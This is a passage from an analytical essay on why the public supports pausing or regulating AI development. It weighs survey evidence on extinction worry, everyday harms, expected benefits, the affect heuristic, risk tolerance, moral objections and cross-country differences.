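The survey by Elsey and Moss allows a rough check of how much of the support everyday worry can explain. In it, 72% of adults worried little or not at all in daily life and 51% backed a pause, so at least 23% of adults, almost half of the pause's supporters, backed one without worrying much. Fear of extinction can't account for all of the remaining support. Even if the 28% who worried more and the 22% who thought extinction at least moderately likely were entirely different people, and all of them backed a pause, they would total 50%, just short of the 51% who did, and the two groups surely overlap.

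Some of the remaining supporters may think that even a slight chance of extinction is enough to justify restraint, as the decision rule allows. Others may worry about AI's effects on other people. Clearer Thinking found that 55% of its participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. Worry in daily life is therefore an incomplete measure of concern about everyday harms, and the 23% figure overstates how many supporters had no such concern.

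The stronger evidence is Elsey and Moss's regression, in which belief in extinction, daily worry and the expected balance of good and harm each predicted support for a pause. So everyday harms are probably part of the reason people want a pause, and extinction very likely is too.

The everyday-harms explanation fits support for regulation much better, since someone who dismisses the risk of extinction still has good reason to want companies to report accidents. Engagious found that, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants backed six measures, including government testing, incident reports, a "kill switch" and more say for citizens over data centres. Conservatives were readier to accept these specific measures than "more regulation" in general.

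Among likely voters, 82% agreed that smarter-than-human AI should be held back until companies can control it, which suggests that many have control in mind as well as everyday harms. Pausing the development of more capable AI would do nothing about scams that existing models make easy, and little about the privacy of data that companies already hold. People worried only about these harms would have little reason to support the proposal. Those worried about job losses would have more reason to support it, since a slowdown would give workers more time to adapt.

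A more decisive test would put belief in extinction and separate ratings of concern about jobs, scams, privacy, power and other issues into one model of support for a slowdown. No published study appears to have done this. Bullock and colleagues averaged extinction with broader harms, while Lundgren and Tallberg's regression in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* uses one question on whether AI is a risk or an opportunity. *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* found that 62% of Germans and 64% of Spaniards wanted much stricter oversight of commercial AI research. It tests beliefs about AI's economic effects as predictors, but not beliefs about catastrophe. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) includes voters' ratings of 18 separate risks, but its policy questions are about how best to regulate.

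The closest evidence comes from a second German network. The interviewers asked everyone who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, to explain why, and the survey team coded the answers. Cremaschi and colleagues grouped them into five themes: jobs, loss of control, misuse, data and misinformation, and effects on society. With all five in the network, none explained a measurable share of the variation in support for legal requirements. Jobs explained 1.9% of the variation in views on the EU rules, more than any other theme. The concerns may still matter. Almost everyone in this group wanted legal requirements, as in the full sample, and an open answer records only what came to mind first, so a person who mentioned jobs may have been just as afraid of losing control.

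Even with better questions, it would be hard to separate the worries in a statistical model, because people who are more worried about one AI harm tend to be more worried about the others. In Clearer Thinking's data, the average correlation between any two of the 16 concerns was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation. The eight concerns in the survey by Palm and colleagues, which range from having a robot doctor to having one's job threatened, form a scale with a reliability of 0.87, which implies an average correlation of about 0.46.

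Suppose that each of the 16 concerns had a correlation of 0.40 with support for a slowdown. Each would then explain 16% of the variation on its own, and together they would explain 31%. But in a regression that included all of them, each would have a standardised coefficient of only 0.40 / (1 + 15 × 0.48), or about 0.05. In a sample of 403 people, the standard error would be about 0.06, so a researcher could not distinguish any single coefficient from zero and might conclude that none of the concerns mattered. A study would need roughly 2,100 respondents for each coefficient to reach twice its standard error, and far more to show that jobs matter more than scams, or extinction more than either.

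## Expected benefits and the wish to slow down

In the decision rule, C, the cost of the measure, includes the benefits that a slowdown would postpone. Someone who expects no benefits from AI and sees no other drawbacks to a slowdown therefore has enough reason to want one even if they put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand or are only mildly worried about scams. Something similar may have happened with genetically modified food in Europe. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* describes an analysis of a European survey in which 60% of respondents saw risks in such food and no benefits, so in their view they would lose nothing by refusing it.

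Large expected gains can push a person either way. They raise the cost of delay, but they also raise L, because a catastrophe would destroy the gains along with everything people already have. Let B be the value of AI's benefits if all goes well, L₀ the value of what people already have, and d the share of B that a slowdown would lose. Leaving out other harms and costs, the net value of the slowdown is

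p × r × (L₀ + B) − d × B = p × r × L₀ + B × (p × r − d)

In the table, L₀ is 100, and the slowdown removes a tenth of the risk and loses 1% of the benefits.

| Value of AI's benefits (B) | Net value if the catastrophe estimate is 5% | Net value if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 (support) | 2 (support) |
| 100 | 0 (break-even) | 3 (support) |
| 1,000 | −4.5 (oppose) | 12 (support) |

As people expect more benefit from AI, those who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% become less supportive of the slowdown, while those who put it at 20% become more supportive, because they want to secure the gains. A survey that mixed both groups might find no link between expected benefits and views on a slowdown, even if every respondent had weighed the benefits carefully.

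### What Americans expect from AI

Americans expect more from AI in science than in their own lives. In September 2026, CBS News found that they were optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs, and more pessimistic than optimistic overall. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports similarly mixed views from the same month. Views are more negative on familiar matters such as privacy and jobs. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes an April poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps. The figures were 56% and 21% for job creation, and 42% and 27% for the national economy.

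Many people who want AI to slow down still want its potential benefits. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% called AI's development too fast and most adults thought it highly important for the government to grow the economy. Since both groups are majorities, at least some people must hold both views.

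In Elsey and Moss's survey, people who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. But the question measured only the balance between the two, so a person who expects enormous benefits and enormous dangers may give the same answer as one who expects little of either. Under the rule, these two people have very different reasons for wanting or rejecting a slowdown. Researchers need separate questions about risk and benefit to tell them apart, and people's answers to those questions are not independent.

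### The affect heuristic

People usually judge dangerous technologies to be less useful than average. They tend to see nuclear power as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines as the reverse, according to *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*. Yet one might expect the dangerous technologies in use to be more useful than average, since societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

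A common explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by how good or bad they feel about it overall. Someone who likes AI will tend to think it safe and useful, even without having looked at any evidence, and someone who dislikes it will tend to think the opposite.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested this in two experiments. In the first, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to pesticides. About half had roughly five seconds for each rating. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings of the same item was −0.37 in this hurried group and −0.12 in the other. This fits the idea that people rely more on feeling when they have little time to think, although the groups were small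 and the difference was statistically clear for only five items.

The second experiment bears more directly on AI surveys. The researchers gave 213 students in Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text covered either risks or benefits, and described them as either high or low. Students rated both risks and benefits before and after reading. The low-risk text on nuclear power described the industry's safety record and its federal inspectors but did not mention benefits. Students who read it lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, almost as large a change.

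Not everyone responded this way. The texts moved the rating they were about in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Three of the four kinds of text had the predicted effect.

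| What the text claimed | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefits 1.01 points lower |
| Risks are low | Benefits 0.74 points higher |
| Benefits are high | Risks 0.62 points lower |
| Benefits are low | Risks 0.14 points lower |

The low-benefit texts persuaded people that the benefits were low but did not make the technologies seem riskier. Efendic and colleagues also caution that neither study shows that feelings are the cause. A reader might instead reason that the government would inspect an industry so closely only if it was worth having.

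If AI is like nuclear power in this respect, people who become convinced that it is dangerous will also see it as less useful. A warning about extinction could then raise support for a slowdown in two ways, by raising people's catastrophe estimates (p) and by lowering what they expect to lose from a slowdown (C). People who become convinced that AI is overhyped would also expect to lose less from a slowdown, but would not raise their catastrophe estimates.

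### Why two predictors may be one cause

The affect heuristic makes it risky to read the coefficients for risk and benefit in a regression as the effects of two separate beliefs. Suppose that a general feeling about AI is the only thing that links people's answers. People who like AI more give higher benefit ratings (a correlation of 0.70), lower risk ratings (−0.70) and less support for a slowdown (−0.60). Risk ratings then have a correlation of 0.42 with support for a slowdown, benefit ratings one of −0.42, and the two ratings one of −0.49 with each other. In a regression with both ratings, the standardised coefficient for risk is

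(0.42 − 0.49 × 0.42) / (1 − 0.49²) ≈ 0.28

and the coefficient for benefit is −0.28. A researcher would see two predictors of equal strength, each apparently working with the other held fixed, when neither belief affects policy views at all. Each rating is an imperfect sign of the same feeling, so each adds something to the prediction.

Bullock and colleagues did not include a separate measure of expected benefit in their models, so their coefficient of 0.49 between perceived risk and support for a slowdown probably includes some of the influence of expecting little benefit from AI or simply disliking it. Their measure of trust in AI technology may have absorbed part of that influence, but people can trust a chatbot without finding it useful.

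### AI surveys that measure risk and benefit separately

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows how much a risk rating can differ from a catastrophe estimate. Its 1,100 respondents rated possible developments over the next ten years for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value, on scales running from negative (low) to positive (high).

| In 10 years, AI ... | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Overall |
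|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 67.7% | 68.4% | −27.0% | −66.1% |
| supervises our private life | 55.6% | 67.1% | −27.6% | −50.6% |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18.1% | 57.2% | −23.8% | −45.8% |
| destroys humanity | −19.8% | 42.3% | −29.4% | −43.4% |
| acts as a judge in court | −28.7% | 64.6% | −26.0% | −43.3% |

On average, people rated AI judges as riskier than the destruction of humanity, although they thought AI judges were even less likely. They also gave the two almost the same overall value, so they can't have been multiplying probability by severity. Perhaps they quickly rated each item by how uneasy it made them, and extinction felt too remote to disturb them as much as a computer sentencing people.

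Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch developed a more compact measure that asks about society as a whole. One set of statements covers benefits: that AI will expand the economy, help governments plan, help parties communicate with voters and help humanity deal with existential threats. The other covers risks: that AI will destroy jobs, take control over people's lives, help parties manipulate voters and, if unchecked, threaten humanity's existence. A person can score high on both. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) used an earlier version with 1,850 respondents, who agreed more that unchecked AI could pose an existential threat (4.91 on a seven-point scale) than that AI would help against such threats (3.76).

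*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) used the two sets to predict support for six military uses of AI, from planning evacuation routes to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. It surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Expected benefits were by far the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.63. Perceived risks had a positive coefficient of 0.13, so among people who expected equal benefits from AI, those who saw more danger in it were slightly more willing to let the military use it. Both coefficients were higher for the defence system (0.74 and 0.19).

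The researchers had predicted the opposite for risk. They suggest that people who think AI is powerful and expect rival states to arm themselves with it may conclude that their own country needs it too. People may also rate the risks highly because they think AI matters. Some people tend to agree with statements or choose high numbers, which could raise their scores for risk, benefit and support together. The researchers also expected people with more confidence in international rules to be less supportive of military AI, but they were more supportive.

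These results show that people can think AI is dangerous and still want more of it, at least when they imagine an opponent who won't hold back. The results don't extend to support for a slowdown, which Bullock and colleagues found was strongly associated with greater perceived risk.

Experience with AI seems to be linked more strongly to hope than to lower concern. In the survey by Palm and colleagues, people who had used a tool such as ChatGPT scored 0.86 points higher on support for further AI development, on a seven-point scale, but only 0.26 points lower on concern. Regular users know what benefits they would miss. Some of the difference must also arise because people who already like AI are more likely to try it.

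### Willingness to take risks

Two people who agree about AI's dangers and benefits may still disagree about whether to go ahead, because one is more willing to take risks. In Charles Jones's economic model, described earlier, the risk of extinction that a person would accept falls from 33% to 2% or less if the value of extra wealth declines faster as the person gets richer.

The best evidence that willingness to take risks matters to public opinion on AI comes from *Support for AI Development*, by the sociologist Jason Jones (2026). Since April 2024, Jones has used an automated survey to ask 11 Americans a day whether they support further development of AI, on a scale from −3 to 3, and how willing they generally are to take risks, from 0 to 10. By the end of May 2026, he had surveyed 8,551 people. Support for AI development was 0.203 points higher for each additional point on the risk scale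 (95% confidence interval 0.189 to 0.218). The predicted difference between the most cautious and the most daring people is therefore about two points, roughly the distance from neutral to "agree".

This coefficient is not standardised, so it can't be compared with the 0.49 or 0.63 above. The confidence interval's width and the sample size imply a correlation of about 0.28, if the regression had no other predictors. Willingness to take risks would then account for about 8% of the variation in support, similar to the share of pessimism about AI that worry about jobs explained in YouGov's poll.

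Jason Jones takes the result to mean that people see AI as risky and that those who tolerate risk mind this less. That is plausible, but the survey didn't measure how dangerous or useful people think AI is. Risk-tolerant people may see less danger in AI, or expect to benefit from the upheaval. Sex may also explain part of the link between risk tolerance and support. Men averaged 1.34 on support and women 0.67, and men generally describe themselves as more willing to take risks.

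In Jason Jones's data, average support for further AI development has fallen since the spring of 2025, but it was still slightly positive, at 0.46, over the last 30 days. In the same month, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. The samples differ, since Jones recruits from a panel of paid online respondents, among whom older people are slightly more supportive of AI than younger ones. Even so, it seems likely that many Americans want AI developed, but more slowly.

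### Who people think will gain

In the May 2026 YouGov poll, 64% of Americans thought it unlikely that AI would bring economic gains that benefit everyone, and only 8% thought it very likely, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). A person who thinks this unlikely can expect AI to create enormous wealth and still give that wealth a low value in the decision rule, because she expects other people to get it and so would lose little from a delay.

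It is less clear that such a person would want a slowdown, since she might prefer that the wealth be shared. JUST Capital, which surveys Americans about business, found that 65% think everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026) reports that in June 2026 nearly seven in ten supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Support was still 64% when the question named Senator Bernie Sanders as a backer. Such a fund would be worth more if AI companies grew quickly, so it would give citizens a reason to oppose a slowdown.

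Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, concludes instead that voters want the government to protect them and level the playing field, not send out cheques. The disagreement may result from question wording, because people readily accept a share of someone else's profits when a pollster offers it. The firm also found that 79% worry that the government has no plan for industries that AI displaces. They may doubt that any scheme to share the wealth will reach them, so slowing AI down could seem the safer request.

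Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the people who expect the gains to go to companies and the rich are the same people who want restraint. The totals from the May poll don't show how much the two groups overlap. If 64% doubt that everyone will benefit and 71% say AI is moving too fast, at least 35% must hold both views. About 45% would hold both if the views were unrelated, but the totals are equally consistent with a higher or lower share.

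Party differences weakly suggest that doubts about shared gains lead people to think AI is moving too fast. Democrats were the most sceptical in May that the gains would be shared, and in September they were more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast. But in YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, so concern about risk could explain the party gap just as well.

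An experiment could separate these reasons, but none published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied what people read about AI's benefits and then measured their support for a slowdown or for regulation. The closest experiment, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether a proposed rule put safety or innovation first, which changes the rule's purpose but not what people expect from AI. A better design would give all respondents the same forecast of how much wealth AI will create, then tell a random half that most of it will go to shareholders and the other half that everyone will get a share. Researchers would also have to ask for catastrophe estimates afterwards, because people who are told that the rich will take the gains may like AI less and therefore think a catastrophe is more likely.

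## Moral objections that do not depend on outcomes

Some people would oppose building certain kinds of AI even if they expected no catastrophe, no everyday harm and large benefits. The decision rule used so far leaves them out, but an extra term brings most of them in. Let M be the weight a person gives to the wrong that a measure would prevent, apart from any harm that follows from it. She then backs the measure if

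p × r × L + H + M > C

If M alone exceeds C, she supports the measure even when p and H are zero. A very large benefit from AI would raise C and could change her mind, but no C is large enough to change an absolutist's. Survey researchers have mostly looked for absolutists, so they tend to miss people who think AI is wrong but would accept it for a large enough benefit.

M also depends on the policy. A person who thinks nobody should ever build a certain machine has much more reason to want a ban than a slowdown, because a slowdown only postpones the wrong.

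### The arguments

The objection that AI is unnatural rests on the idea that some activities are done properly only when the right kind of being does them. On this view, comforting a grieving friend is something one living person does for another, and a program that produces the same words only imitates this, however much better the friend feels. The usual reply is that spectacles and vaccines are unnatural too, and few people think them wrong for that reason. A defender of the objection then has to explain why naturalness matters in friendship but not in medicine. One possible answer is that vaccines matter only for their effects, whereas a friendship consists partly in who the friend is.

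People who accuse AI developers of "playing God" object to humans taking on the role of creator. In the religious version, creating minds belongs to God, and humans who attempt it overstep. The secular version is that nobody has the authority to decide what another being will want or whether it can suffer, and anyone who builds a thinking being decides both. Parents also create minds, but they don't choose their child's goals or own the child. Some people use the phrase only to warn that overreaching ends in disaster, which is an objection about outcomes that good enough evidence of safety would answer.

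Others object that AI is being developed without their consent. A surgeon who operates without permission wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. By the same reasoning, a company that transforms everyone's life without their agreement wrongs them even if they end up richer. Proof that AI is safe would not remove this objection, but a public vote in favour might. The main difficulty with requiring consent is that if everyone had to agree, any one person could block a technology as useful as electricity. A workable version needs a collective procedure, such as a referendum or a law, and a reason why the result binds those who disagree.

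### How surveys identify absolutists

The standard survey questions come from research on protected values, which people refuse to trade for money or other gains. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, put them to 859 US adults in 2013. Participants agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. The first was that they did not oppose it. The second, "This should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks", tests for consequence-insensitive opposition. The third was that allowing some of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much (quantity insensitivity), and the fourth was that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it (universalism).

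Scott and colleagues excluded 56 people who said both that they did not oppose genetic engineering and that it should be prohibited regardless. Of the remaining participants, 64% opposed genetic engineering. Among these opponents, 71% (46% of all remaining participants) said it should be prohibited regardless. These absolutists were also the most disgusted by stories of people eating modified food, averaging 5.48 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.42 for other opponents and 2.62 for supporters.

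The researchers suspect that people across the political spectrum value naturalness for different reasons. Liberals may feel connected to nature and object to harming it, while conservatives may see nature as part of God's creation and object to scientists altering it.

Later surveys found even more absolutism. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025), a study of 1,599 people, 81% of opponents in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France opposed such food regardless of the consequences. These opponents were more willing than others to campaign against it and more in favour of restricting it.

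### Moral opposition to AI

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same kind of opposition to AI. The paper's first version covered two studies, and the newest covers four. It was still a working paper in June 2026, when Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) described it in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*.

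The first of the four studies measured moral language in 69,890 US news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI used about as much moral language as those about genetically modified organisms and vaccines, with surges after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. These findings are evidence about what editors print. Moral language also doesn't show indifference to outcomes, since calling it shameful to let chatbots harm children is an objection to a consequence.

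In the surveys that followed, representative samples of Americans gave their views on several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI, depending on the application. Most of these opponents gave the absolutist answer on all three tests: benefits would not change their view, the amount of use made no difference, and the use would be wrong everywhere. An early version of the paper reports that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companions and legal tools, but not for a fourth application, which appears to have been chatbots.

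The majority finding therefore applies only to opponents. If, for example, 60% of the opponents of each application were absolutists, absolutists would make up about 4% of all Americans for the least opposed application and 26% for the most opposed. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Michael Inzlicht, a co-author, also stresses that people who moralise AI are a minority. The table compares AI with modified food. The whole-sample figures for the three countries come from a 2019 talk by Inbar, Scott and Rozin, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, and closely match the shares of opponents published in 2025.

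| Subject and source | Oppose it | Absolutists among opponents | Absolutists among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified plants and animals, US, 2013 (Scott and colleagues) | 64% | 71% | 46% |
| The same, US (Inbar and colleagues) | 65% | 81% | 53% |
| The same, Germany (Inbar and colleagues) | 83% | 87% | 73% |
| The same, France (Inbar and colleagues) | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Uses of AI, US (Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues) | 6% to 44% | Most | A minority |

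The researchers also tested whether people moralise particular applications or AI as a whole. They used structural equation models, which represent unobserved attitudes as factors. If people judged each application separately, the best-fitting model should have one factor for art, another for legal tools and so on. A single factor fitted best, meaning that people who condemned one use of AI tended to condemn the others. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues conclude that opinions about particular uses follow from a general moral sentiment. But distrust of technology companies, or a habit of agreeing with statements, would also make the answers correlate.

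The moralisers usually gave practical reasons when asked. This makes the polls on everyday harms harder to interpret, because a person who says that AI takes jobs or makes mistakes may have condemned it before thinking of either. The practical reasons may still be sincere. Someone can believe both that AI art is wrong in itself and that it ruins illustrators' livelihoods, and mention the livelihoods because a stranger is more likely to find that persuasive.

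For the last study, the researchers invited earlier participants back after 75 or 573 days for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42% less. This is the paper's best evidence that the earlier answers reflect something lasting, because random answers would not predict behaviour a year and a half later. It is weaker evidence that the objection is moral, because a person who thinks AI is unreliable, or just dislikes it, would also avoid it. Someone who refuses to use AI may also have no wish to stop others from using it.

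### Whether people mean "no matter the benefits"

Critics of the food research doubt that many absolutists exist. *No Absolutism Here* (2016) points out that perceived harm was the strongest predictor in the original data. In Scott and colleagues' regression predicting support for legal restrictions, the standardised coefficient was 0.55 for perceived risk and 0.12 for disgust. *No Absolutism Here* calculates that risk accounts for 30 times as much variance as disgust. Scott and colleagues replied that a method that allows for the overlap between the two gives 30% for risk and 8% for disgust, a ratio of less than four.

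Even on the lower ratio, perceived risk matters a great deal in a population where nearly half say it is irrelevant. One explanation is the affect heuristic, by which disgust could make modified food seem dangerous. Scott and colleagues allowed for this in a model and found that disgust has a total effect of 0.34 on support for restrictions. The other explanation is that the absolutists do care about risk and answered the question inaccurately.

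Royzman and colleagues, in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?*, tested the second explanation in five studies. They found that most apparent absolutists did not understand the key question, could not validly answer it, or both. To answer it, a person who is sure that modified food causes illness has to imagine and judge modified food that doesn't. If she can't imagine it, she will probably judge the food she already fears and agree that it should be prohibited. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not validly answer it, absolutism fell almost to zero. After they helped opponents imagine a world in which modified food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it there.

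The original survey contains a small sign of the same problem. Of the 422 people who agreed that genetic engineering should be prohibited regardless, 56 (13%) also said that they did not oppose it. Some absolutists also change their minds. In the 2019 talk, Inbar and colleagues report that between 9% and 31% did so, depending on which of four messages they read about subjects such as safety, naturalness and playing God. Some of these people might have answered differently a second time without reading anything, but that would also mean their first answers were not firm convictions.

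In an online pilot by Scott and colleagues, 29% of people who read ten arguments for genetically modified food before answering were absolutists, compared with 35% of those who answered before reading them. With 337 people in the comparison, the difference could be chance. If the arguments had no effect, it may be because people didn't believe them rather than because they refused to consider benefits.

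The criticism probably applies in part to AI, because Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues used the same three tests, but how far it applies may depend on the application. Most people can picture a harmless AI image on a birthday card, so an opponent who says she would object to AI art regardless may well have understood the question. But she may still be thinking of the artists whose work trained the system, a consequence that the word "beneficial" doesn't clearly rule out. The problem would be worse for superintelligence, because a respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 50% is unlikely to be able to set that aside and report how she would feel about a machine that was certain to be safe.

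The follow-up study gives the AI answers some support that the food answers lack. Scott and colleagues note that many opponents of modified food probably eat it regularly without knowing, so their behaviour is weak evidence of their convictions. Still, nobody appears to have repeated Royzman and colleagues' tests with questions about AI. Until somebody does, the share of AI opponents who call themselves consequence-insensitive is best treated as an upper limit on the true share.

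### Whether unnaturalness adds to risk and benefit

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) avoided hypothetical questions in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*. They asked 589 Americans about things that people or organisations might do with or to AI, giving each participant a random 12 from a list of 100. Participants ticked any of five descriptions that applied to each one (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability), then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Letting AI decide on launching nuclear weapons had the lowest average rating, at 1.31, and thanking an AI assistant had the highest, at 6.01.

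The researchers used the share of people who ticked each description to predict the average acceptability of each application. They made each prediction with a model fitted to the other 99 applications. The five descriptions explained 91.4% of the variation between applications, while risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%.

Unnaturalness accounts for part of that difference. With the other four descriptions held fixed, an increase of ten percentage points in the share of people who called an application unnatural predicted acceptability that was 0.16 points lower for personal uses, 0.26 points lower for uses by organisations, and 0.27 points lower for ways of treating AI systems, such as insulting or deleting them. Risk and dishonesty also predicted acceptability in all three groups, but benefit clearly did so only for personal uses.

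The 91.4% describes differences between average ratings. Differences between applications made up only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, so the five descriptions predict roughly a third of that variation (0.914 × 0.367). This is still a lot, but it leaves most of the disagreement between people unexplained.

People may also tick "unnatural" because they already find something unacceptable. Eriksson and colleagues tested this by comparing people who accepted an application with people who rejected it. The two groups tended to agree about which applications were more unnatural than others, with a correlation of 0.55. When the researchers gave both groups equal weight, so that neither could dominate the result, the descriptions still explained 46.6% of the variation in acceptability. People keeping their answers consistent probably explains some of the original figure but leaves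 much of it unexplained.

A tick also records only whether people consider something risky, not how risky they think it is. Slightly more people called it risky to let AI launch conventional weapons (97%) than nuclear ones (94%), although a nuclear war would be far worse. If people also tend to call the most dangerous uses unnatural, the ticks for unnaturalness could reflect some of the danger that the ticks for risk miss. This effect is probably limited, because the two descriptions correlated at only 0.18 across applications. Unnaturalness had a stronger, negative correlation with benefit (−0.62).

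Judgments that an application is unnatural don't seem to be fixed, either. People with experience of an application were less likely to call it unnatural, which could mean that familiarity weakens the objection or that people avoid applications they find unnatural.

There is less evidence about the "playing God" objection, and the closest comes from the items on how people treat AI. Participants found it fairly acceptable for an organisation to shut down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing (5.24), and for a person to delete an AI companion that asks not to be "killed" (4.75). Most of them evidently did not believe that such a machine has a strong claim to exist. Someone who thinks humans should not create minds could also find both acts acceptable, since she would say that nobody should have built the machine.

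### From using AI to building it

These studies mostly concern uses of AI, and people may object to a use of AI without objecting to its development, or the reverse. Someone who finds an AI girlfriend repellent, for example, may be glad for companies to build more capable AI that discovers drugs. None of these studies reports whether people who moralise AI also want a slowdown, a pause or a ban. The AIMS survey included a question about a ban on developing sentient AI, but not about whether supporters would still want one if sentient AI proved harmless.

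Jungherr and colleagues used a measure closer to policy in their nine-country survey on military AI. They asked whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, whether autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and whether using them is morally unacceptable. They designed these statements to capture moral principle separately from worries about civilian deaths or escalation. But a person may call such weapons morally unacceptable because she expects them to kill civilians. The researchers acknowledge that detecting such objections would require questions that vary how well the weapons perform and whom they harm.

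Catastrophe estimates could still predict policy preferences fairly well even if many people held absolute views about AI development. Suppose half the public has estimates high enough to justify a ban, and everyone follows the decision rule. The correlation between having a high estimate and supporting a ban is then 1. If a random fifth of the public instead wants a ban whatever their estimate, the correlation falls to 0.82. It would still be 0.61 if absolutists made up 46% of the public, as they apparently did for genetically modified food in 2013.

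Absolutists are unlikely to be a random group, though. If people rate AI as dangerous because they condemn it, they will have both high estimates and strict policy views. In the example, if all the absolutists had high estimates, the correlation would stay at 1, even though lowering their estimates would not change their support for a ban. Moral opposition can therefore make policy views seem to follow catastrophe estimates more closely than they do.

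### Wanting a say

The standard tests can easily miss an objection based on consent. Suppose a woman would accept superintelligence if the public voted for it, but would otherwise oppose it however large the benefits. She might agree that it should be prohibited regardless of the benefits, because no vote has taken place. But she would disagree that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it. A researcher who required agreement with both statements would not count her as a moral opponent, although no evidence of safety could change her mind.

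The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and, as a separate condition, the public strongly supports it. Pollsters usually ask only about the first condition, such as whether to hold AI back until it is proven safe or controllable.

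There is better evidence that people want a say over how others use AI and who regulates it. Eriksson and colleagues cite a September 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which most Americans wanted more control over the use of AI. Participants in the Engagious focus groups wanted citizens to have more say over data centres, and people in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study preferred AI rules written by governments to rules written by technology firms. People may still want control because of outcomes, since they may expect to be safer if they or their representatives decide.

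The food research weakly suggests that people care about consent apart from safety. Scott and colleagues described people eating the same modified food knowingly or unknowingly. In three of the four stories, participants were more disgusted when the person did not know, although the food was no more dangerous. The researchers had not predicted this and suspect that participants thought the sellers had deceived the eaters. Being disgusted by a hidden ingredient is different from demanding a vote on superintelligence, but in both cases people object to someone else making the choice for them.

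To test the demand for public approval directly, researchers could tell all respondents that independent scientists agree a planned superintelligence is safe, then tell a random half that the public has approved it in a referendum and the other half that the company will proceed without one. If respondents believe the scientists and do not treat the vote as further evidence of safety, any difference in support would show how much approval matters to them apart from safety. The researchers would also have to specify which country or countries voted, because a vote in the United States would not give the consent of people in India or Germany, who would also be affected.

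## How countries differ in optimism and in support for regulation

Most of the surveys discussed so far are American, and Americans worry about AI more than most other people do. In the available surveys, countries that worry more about AI don't reliably want more regulation, though they should if policy views follow worry. China, for example, is one of the most optimistic countries about AI and also one of the most supportive of regulating it. However, more pessimistic countries do tend to prefer more strongly rules that put safety ahead of innovation.

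These comparisons use general worry and optimism because none of the multi-country surveys appears to measure how likely people think human extinction from AI is. The closest is the nine-country study of military AI by Jungherr and colleagues, whose risk scale includes agreement with one statement about a threat to humanity's existence. The policy questions are also about regulation, not a slowdown, pause or ban.

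### Countries differ more in hope than in worry

The newest series, the Ipsos AI Monitor, covers 32 countries. According to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous. Worldwide, almost as many people say AI makes them nervous as say it excites them, and often the same people say both. These attitudes shifted suddenly when ChatGPT appeared but have changed little since 2023.

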